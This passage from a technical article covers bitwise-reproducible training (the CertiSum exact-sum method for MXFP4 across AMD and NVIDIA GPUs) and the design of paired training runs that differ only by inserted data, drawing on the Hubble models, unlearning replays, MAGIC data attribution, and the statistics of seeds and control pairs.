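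The partial sums then have to be added without rounding, whether they come from one GPU or several. Suppose two GPUs have exact partial sums of 16,777,217 and −16,777,216 units. FP32 can't represent 16,777,217, so if the first GPU rounds its result before sending it, it sends 16,777,216 and the total is 0. CertiSum sends integers instead, gets the correct total of 1, and rounds once, after the last addition. The absolute values of the two partial sums add up to less than $2^{31}$, so a 32-bit integer can hold any intermediate total.

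In attention, CertiSum computes the numerator and denominator exactly and rounds only the quotient. The running maximum of the scores depends on the order in which a kernel reads the keys, so CertiSum replaces it with a reference value from fixed positions in the text.

The backward pass follows the same rules. Gradients from different GPUs or micro-batches are partial sums of one longer sum, and CertiSum merges them exactly. This works only if every layout divides the text and the matrices at multiples of 32, because a block split across two GPUs would need a scale based on both parts.

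The quick check saves only some of the work, because CertiSum sends attention and nearly all weight gradients straight to its exact kernels. These kernels perform 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a step, even though 99.2% of outputs need no more than 24 bits. When CertiSum uses ordinary hardware in the forward pass, it has to repair between 0.02% and 0.97% of the outputs.

### Two hundred steps on AMD and NVIDIA

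When Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum in their 200-step comparison of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, the losses were bitwise identical at every step for both datasets, whether they used one GPU of each make or four. The fingerprints of the arrays and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer state also matched.

Besides exact sums, identical results required both makes of GPU to produce the same values for functions such as exponentials, which a processor can only approximate. The researchers gave both the same lookup tables for two of these functions and specified how others were rounded.

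In the elastic test, which changed the layout every 40 steps, CertiSum's saved weights and optimizer states also matched those of a control run that stayed on one GPU. In the test with 32 general-knowledge questions, all of CertiSum's answers and the probabilities of every possible token stayed the same when the researchers changed the batch size and the number of GPUs.

No experiment moved a job with sums split across GPUs from one vendor to the other, though a real job might combine these conditions. In the comparison of AMD and NVIDIA, each of the four GPUs computed its own share of the outputs, so no sum was split across GPUs. The elastic test did split sums across GPUs, but only on AMD.

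The researchers prove that the results must agree if the software and hardware meet the stated conditions, so the runs mainly test whether those conditions are met. This makes the shortness of the runs less of a weakness, but they could still miss a mistake in a path that the program rarely takes. For example, the 18-word integer path handled at most 0.05% of the matrix arithmetic in separate 30-step measurements. Each comparison between vendors covered about 800,000 tokens per run, while Open-1B trained on 400 billion. The tests also started from a pre-trained model, so they don't cover the first steps of training from scratch, when weights and gradients may have a different range.

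The tests used at most four GPUs, and each layout used only one kind of parallelism. Large jobs combine several kinds across many servers and may add pipeline parallelism or mixture-of-experts layers. The proofs cover any way of splitting the sums, but the tests did not check for errors in the additional software or measure how long exact merging would take on a large network.

CertiSum also works only for MXFP4. Rhyner and colleagues expect it to extend to MXFP6 and to NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, with new limits and kernels. With MXFP8, fewer sums would pass the quick check. They don't claim that it would extend to BF16, whose wider significand leaves far less room for exact sums in FP32.

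### What exact sums cost

Rhyner and colleagues timed CertiSum against a version of the same program without exact sums, on one to four AMD GPUs and with three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. A training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer with 16,384 tokens or more, and 15.4% to 77.3% longer with smaller inputs. The two programs also differed in how the GPUs communicated and in clock speed, so the exact sums may not account for all of the extra time. The researchers did not time CertiSum on NVIDIA hardware.

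At the larger sizes, CertiSum was still as fast as ordinary BF16 training or up to 1.24 times faster, because 4-bit multiplication saves so much time. For Qwen3-8B-Base on one GPU with four texts of 4,096 tokens, a step took about 524 milliseconds in ordinary MXFP4, 823 with CertiSum and 935 in BF16, so exact sums used up about 70% of the time the 4-bit format saved. With tensor parallelism and small inputs, CertiSum was 5% to 36% slower than BF16.

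The extra time also depends on the training data. Switching from web text to source code made CertiSum's steps take 16% to 22% longer, mostly because of additional checks, repairs and exact multiplications. The step times of the other two programs changed by less than 0.5%. A developer can't use a short test on different data to predict how much time a long run will take.

The published costs of the four systems have different baselines:

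| System | What can change without changing the result | Backward pass | Reported cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyScale | Number of data-parallel GPUs, sometimes their type | Covered | Under 1%, or 236% for convolutions on mixed GPU types | Nondeterministic training |
| Tree-based kernels | Batch size and tensor-parallel degree | Not described | 22% to 63% more time | Ordinary BF16 inference |
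| Open-1B | Make of processor, if the replay imitates the original layout | Covered | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | Ordinary BF16 training |
| CertiSum | Make of GPU and layout | Covered | 11.8% to 60.5% more time for larger inputs | MXFP4 training without exact sums |

If EasyScale's figures hold for the team's model, a team that trains in BF16 and only needs to add or remove data-parallel GPUs can get identical results with little overhead. If the same BF16 run must also give identical results on another make of processor, RepOps is the only measured option of these four, and it takes about nine to twelve times as long as ordinary training.

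## Paired runs that differ only by inserted data

To find out what a set of documents does to a language model, researchers can train the model twice, once with the documents and once without. These *paired runs* share their initial weights, data order and settings, and differ only in the inserted data. Run-to-run determinism is enough to keep GPU noise out of the comparison, because both runs can use the same machines and layout. But the inserted text is also a small disturbance, which training enlarges like any other. The difference between the two models therefore combines what the model learned from the text with accidental changes of a kind that almost any other text would have caused.

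Memorization researchers use such pairs to measure how often a text must appear before a model can repeat it. Unlearning researchers, who try to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, use the run without the data as an example of what successful removal would produce. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, can use a pair to find which internal changes a set of documents caused.

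In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained standard models on English web text and perturbed models on the same text with book passages, biographies, test questions and other material inserted. Their eight main models form four pairs of one standard and one perturbed model, one pair for each combination of size (one or eight billion parameters) and amount of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens).

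### Replacing text instead of adding it

Adding documents to the dataset shifts everything after them. In the packed data stream that Donaghy and colleagues built for Open-1B, inserting a 300-token document and its separator would move all later text by 301 tokens, so every later window would begin and end at different points in the text. Adding the document to a source file can disrupt the data more, because shuffling 1,001 documents usually gives a completely different order from shuffling 1,000, even with the same seed.

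Replacing text of equal length avoids the shift. Suppose each window has four tokens and the inserted text is "x y":

| Method | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insertion | A B C D | E F G H | I J K L |
| Text added | A B x y | C D E F | G H I J |
| Text replaced | A B x y | E F G H | I J K L |

Wei and colleagues replace text in four steps:

1. They choose a training sequence from the standard run at random.
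2. They choose a gap between two documents in that sequence.
3. They put the new text into the gap, with a separator on each side.
4. They cut the sequence back to its original 2,048 tokens without shortening the new text.

Each sequence received at most one insertion, and sequences without one kept their content and position. The insertions averaged about 98 tokens. In the smaller dataset, they made up 0.08% of the tokens and affected 1.67% of the sequences. The researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text, so that the training data contained the intended number of copies.

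Replacement has its own side effects, because the perturbed model is never trained on the displaced text and the rest of the affected sequence follows different text. These effects matter little with short insertions, but a researcher who replaces whole documents should choose the displaced text at random. Otherwise the comparison could measure the loss of good text as well as the effect of the new text.

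### Other ways an insertion changes the run

Even if the rest of the data stays in place, inserted text can change how the program processes it:

| What the insertion changes | Effect on the rest of the run | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the batch | Another kernel or reduction order | Keep the number and length of sequences fixed |
| Number of tokens in the loss | Every other token gets a different weight | Sum the loss or divide it by a fixed number |
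| Number of random draws | All later draws shift | Use a counter-based generator or reseed every batch |
| Length of the gradient | Clipping shrinks the whole update | Log the clipping factor |
| Load on the experts | Other tokens may miss their expert | Log the tokens that exceed the limit |

An unlearning experiment shows how much the shape of a batch can affect a model's final weights. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) trained models on a set of sequences, then replayed the training without some of them in three ways. The first replay kept each deleted sequence's slot but filled it with dummy text that had zero weight in the loss. The second left the deleted sequences out of their batches, which made those batches smaller. The third repacked the remaining sequences into new batches. The table gives the distance between the final weights of the first replay and those of each of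 the other two, for a model with 160 million parameters.

| Sequences deleted | Smaller batches | Repacked batches |
|---|---|---|
| 20, early in training | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in training | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 3.24 | 3.19 |

In exact arithmetic, leaving a sequence out should have nearly the same effect as giving it zero weight. Rounding in the smaller batches therefore probably started most of the differences in the "Smaller batches" column. Deleting 20 early sequences led to almost the same distance as deleting 1,013 at random, so the time left for training to enlarge the difference seems to have mattered more than the number of affected batches. The distances don't show how differently the models behave, so X treats them only as proof that the weights differ.

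If the program averages the loss over tokens, inserting data reduces the weight of every other token in the batch. For example, adding 100 tokens to a batch with 1,000 tokens in the loss lowers the weight of each original token from 1/1,000 to 1/1,100, a drop of 9%. Replacing data with new data of equal length prevents this unless the program excludes some tokens from the loss, such as the question in a question-and-answer pair. X sums the loss instead, so removing a sequence leaves the contributions of the others unchanged.

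If the inserted text uses 100 extra random draws, every later draw from an ordinary generator shifts by 100 places, so dropout switches off different units in the two runs from then on. Resetting the generator before each micro-batch, as X does, limits this mismatch to one micro-batch. Counter-based generators avoid the problem if the positions of the other tokens stay the same.

Gradient clipping can make an insertion change how much the other sequences in the batch contribute to an update. Suppose the limit is 1, the value that Wei and colleagues used, and the gradient has length 0.9 without the insertion and 1.25 with it. Clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged but multiplies the second by 0.8, so all the other sequences contribute 20% less to that update. Dynamic loss scaling can have a larger effect if the insertion causes an overflow.

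Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can process from a batch. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and already has 98, five more from an inserted text put it three over the limit. The three tokens left out may come from unrelated documents, and they then skip the expert or go to another one. Replacing a text with one of the same length doesn't prevent this, because the new text's tokens may go to different experts than the old text's did.

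Clipping and expert limits would also apply if the text appeared in ordinary training, so their influence is arguably part of the text's effect. An experiment without them would measure something slightly different. But a researcher who wants to know what a model learned from the text's content should log both, because unusual text could weaken a few updates without teaching the model anything.

### Checking the pair

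To check a pair, the program hashes each batch, along with the weights and optimizer state before each step. If the first insertion is in the batch for step 500, the logs should show the following:

1. The weights and optimizer states match up to the start of step 500. An earlier mismatch means that something other than the inserted text differs between the runs.
2. The batches without insertions match throughout, including after step 500. If they don't, the insertion has probably shifted the packing or the data order.
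3. The states differ after step 500. If they still match, the text may never have reached the loss.

The batch hashes don't cover the random draws or the learning rate. X records these in a log with a 32-byte entry for each micro-batch. Each entry contains a tag for the sequences, the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and a checksum. For the largest model tested, this log and the list of sequence identifiers together took up 0.04% as much space as one checkpoint.

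Even if the paired runs match up to the first insertion, a kernel may still give inconsistent results on the inserted text, or the program may first use a nondeterministic kernel later. The researcher can find such problems by training the run with the insertion twice and checking that both copies match to the end. This check matters most when insertions are frequent, because the paired runs then have few steps to compare before they diverge. In the smaller *Hubble* dataset, a batch of 1,024 sequences had 17 insertions on average, so the runs almost certainly diverge at the first step.

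X ran such repeats on a single GPU with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A replay without deletions reproduced every weight and the optimizer state. The replay with 5% of the sequences deleted also matched a separate reference run that used the same dummies. But the replay and reference programs shared most of their code, so a bug there could have affected both without causing a mismatch.

### Effect and accident in a single pair

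From the first insertion on, two runs can drift apart for reasons unrelated to what the text says. For a test score, the difference in pair $i$ is

$$D_i = \tau + a_i$$

where $\tau$ is the average effect of the inserted data over many seeds and $a_i$ is the accidental part, which depends on the seed and averages zero. A single pair gives only the sum. Determinism removes the contribution of GPU noise to $a_i$ but leaves the part that the insertion itself sets off. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit at the start of training, their image classifiers ended about as different as classifiers with different seeds. A paragraph of text changes the first update far more than that.

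The *Hubble* models show how a single pair of runs can confuse. WSC tests whether a model can tell what pronouns refer to. After 500 billion tokens, the perturbed one-billion-parameter model scored 45% on it and the standard one 41%. After 100 billion tokens, the perturbed model scored 38% and the standard one 43%. The insertions are unlikely to have helped in one case and harmed in the other, so chance is a more likely explanation. Wei and colleagues conclude from a range of tests that the insertions did not harm general ability.

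A large effect can be obvious from one run. Wei's team tested how well an outsider could tell which passages from little-known books had been in the training data of their largest perturbed model. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random inserted passage as more likely to be training data than a random passage left out. Guessing would score 0.5. The simplest method, which compares the model's loss on each passage, scored 0.54 for passages inserted once and 1.0 for passages inserted 256 times.

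This test compares texts within one model. The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the zero-copy texts serving as controls. Because the same model scores every text, a chance variation in training that makes it slightly better or worse overall affects both the inserted texts and the controls. Chance effects on single texts mostly average out in the larger groups, which have more than a thousand texts each.

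Controls within a run can't show how the insertions changed the model as a whole, so the team compared the standard and perturbed models on test questions that were in neither model's training data. Training on other questions from the same test slightly improved results on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, but lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, another pronoun test. Each comparison is between single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

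### Control pairs

A *control pair* shows how much two runs differ without the inserted data. Two runs with identical setups test whether training is deterministic, because their results should be bitwise identical. To measure how much of the difference is accidental, the researcher has to make a meaningless change to one of the runs.

The simplest option is to change one bit of one weight just before the first insertion. This works well early in training, when even tiny changes grow to their full effect. Later in training, it may underestimate the accidental divergence, because a one-bit change can stay small while an inserted paragraph still makes the runs diverge. A closer match would be a weight change along the gradient of a random batch, as in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, scaled to the size of the inserted text's update.

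The best control is usually a run with unrelated text of the same length and style in the same slots. Both runs then lose the same original text and have the same batch shapes, so the comparison isolates the effect of the inserted content. For example, if the inserted documents describe an invented company, the control documents could describe another invented company that does not appear in the test questions.

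With enough controls, even one run with the text of interest can be informative. Suppose a researcher trains 20 models from the same seed, 19 with different neutral texts and one with the text of interest. If that text has no special effect, its model is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. A top score would be reasonable evidence of an effect for that seed.

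X lacked a control when it fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small openly available model, on 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and then replayed the training without 400 of them. The paper compares the models' ratings of true and false answers to these 400 questions by measuring the largest gap between the ratings' cumulative distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). The gap was 0.015 between the original model and the replay, but about 0.21 between either of them and a published model trained without the 400 questions.

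X draws no conclusion about forgetting because it has no matched control or scores from before fine-tuning. Deleting the questions appears to have had almost no effect, but the published model came from a different training run, which could explain the gap by itself. The learning rate was also very low, so the original model may never have learned much about these authors.

### One model or the average model

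A single deterministic pair can answer exactly what would have happened to one particular model if its data had been different. It can't say what the data does on average. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate these questions by splitting the error of a prediction. Let $f(w)$ be a model's loss on a test example, where $w$ gives each training example a weight (1 to include it, 0 to leave it out), and let $\hat f(w)$ be a prediction of that loss. Averaged over the randomness of training, the squared error is

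$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

No method can remove the variance, because it doesn't depend on the data. But if researchers fix the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, the variance is zero, and a perfect prediction for that one model is possible.

MAGIC makes such predictions without retraining. It calculates how the test loss would respond to a small change in each training example's weight, by applying the chain rule backwards through the entire training run. To predict the effect of removing a set $S$ of examples, it adds up these slopes:

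$$\text{change in loss} \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

If two examples have slopes of −0.02 and 0.005, removing both should raise the loss by 0.015.

The method needs the model's state at every step, which would take too much space to store. According to *GUILD* (2026), a paper that applies MAGIC to models that learn by imitation, the algorithm saves a few checkpoints and repeats the updates between them. If those updates don't repeat exactly, the states it recovers differ slightly from the original ones. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation yields predictions for every possible set of removed examples. But each test example needs its own calculation, which Ilyas and Engstrom say takes 3 to 5 times as long as training.

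Researchers tested how well MAGIC predicts a model's loss after some training data is removed. They removed a random 1% of the data, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses, repeating this for many subsets. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data rose towards 20%.

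These results limit the argument about accidents. If training had turned every small change in the data into an unpredictable jump, adding up slopes could not have worked. But Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training methods respond erratically to such changes, and that researchers have to adapt them before this approach works. One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This fits the evidence that training is most sensitive at the beginning, but it means MAGIC can't measure the effect of data from those first steps.

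An effect that is predictable for one model can still be specific to that model. To get the average effect, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several seeds. Unlearning researchers also have to choose between a single run and many. X requires the replay to match one specific run bit for bit, whereas the ideal reference in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) is the whole distribution of models that retraining without the data could produce.

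### Deterministic kernels or more pairs

To estimate the average effect, researchers train several pairs with different seeds and average the differences. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score in each group of runs and $\rho$ the correlation between the two scores in a pair. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

and the standard error of the average over $n$ pairs is

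$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Take $\sigma = 0.22$ percentage points, the spread that Summers and Dinneen measured when only GPU noise varied. If the scores in a pair are uncorrelated, a standard error of 0.05 points requires $2 \times 0.22^2 / 0.05^2 = 38.7$, or 39 pairs. A higher correlation lowers the number quickly:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 |
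| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 4 |

Deterministic kernels can raise $\rho$, but they also slow training. If they add 10% to the time of each run, the same computing budget pays for $n/1.1$ pairs. Compared with uncorrelated runs, determinism then lowers the standard error only if

$$1.1\,(1-\rho) < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho > 0.09$$

The correlation threshold is about 0.02 for an overhead of 2% and 0.27 for an overhead of 37%. If ordinary runs with the same seed are already correlated, determinism has to raise the correlation further to be worthwhile.

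For text inserted at the very start, it may barely pay for itself. Summers and Dinneen's figures allow a rough comparison, if the seed they used was typical and an insertion causes about as much accidental variation as a one-bit change:

| Design | Standard deviation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds within each pair | 0.26 | 55 |
| Same seed, ordinary kernels | 0.22 | 39 |
| Same seed, deterministic kernels | 0.21 | 36 |

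Sharing the seed reduces the number of pairs needed by 16, to 39, and adds no overhead. Deterministic kernels reduce it to 36, but their 10% overhead makes those pairs take as long as 39.6 ordinary ones. The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, which is too imprecise to show which option is better. These figures also come from a small image classifier.

Most researchers don't have enough compute to train dozens of pairs of large models. One *Hubble* model with a billion parameters took about 1,130 GPU-hours to train on 100 billion tokens, so 39 pairs would take about 88,000 GPU-hours. With eight billion parameters, 39 pairs would take almost 600,000, three times what the whole *Hubble* project used. The number of pairs needed depends on the large models' own $\sigma$, which a researcher can estimate from a few control pairs. If the expected effect is ten points and $\sigma$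 is a fraction of a point, one pair is enough.

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Researchers can raise the correlation by inserting the text later in training. They copy a partly trained model, as in Kwok and colleagues' perturbation experiments, but then continue training with the text in only one of the copies. Training is less sensitive after its early phase, so the accidental part of the difference between the copies should be smaller. Determinism is also more valuable at this stage because it keeps GPU noise from separating the copies.

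Branching also saves time. If the copies separate after 90% of training, ten pairs take $0.9 + 20 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as long as one full run, instead of 20 times. Each pair needs its own data order after the branch, or all ten pairs would be identical. The average over the pairs describes the effect on that one checkpoint, so a researcher who wants a more general result has to repeat the experiment from checkpoints trained with other seeds.

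Inserting text late can also change how much of it the model memorizes. Wei and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models with the insertions confined to one half or one quarter of training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same insertions were spread over the whole run. A late branch would therefore overstate how much a model memorizes of text that normally appears throughout its training data.

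Scattered insertions leave little training to share. If $m$ insertions fall at random among $T$ positions, X's formula puts the first one, on average, at position

$$\frac{T+1}{m+1}$$

On average, the runs share about half of training with one insertion and less than 5% with 20. X derived this to estimate how much of a run an unlearning replay must repeat. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, deleting a random 5% of the sequences required restarting from the first step, and the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.
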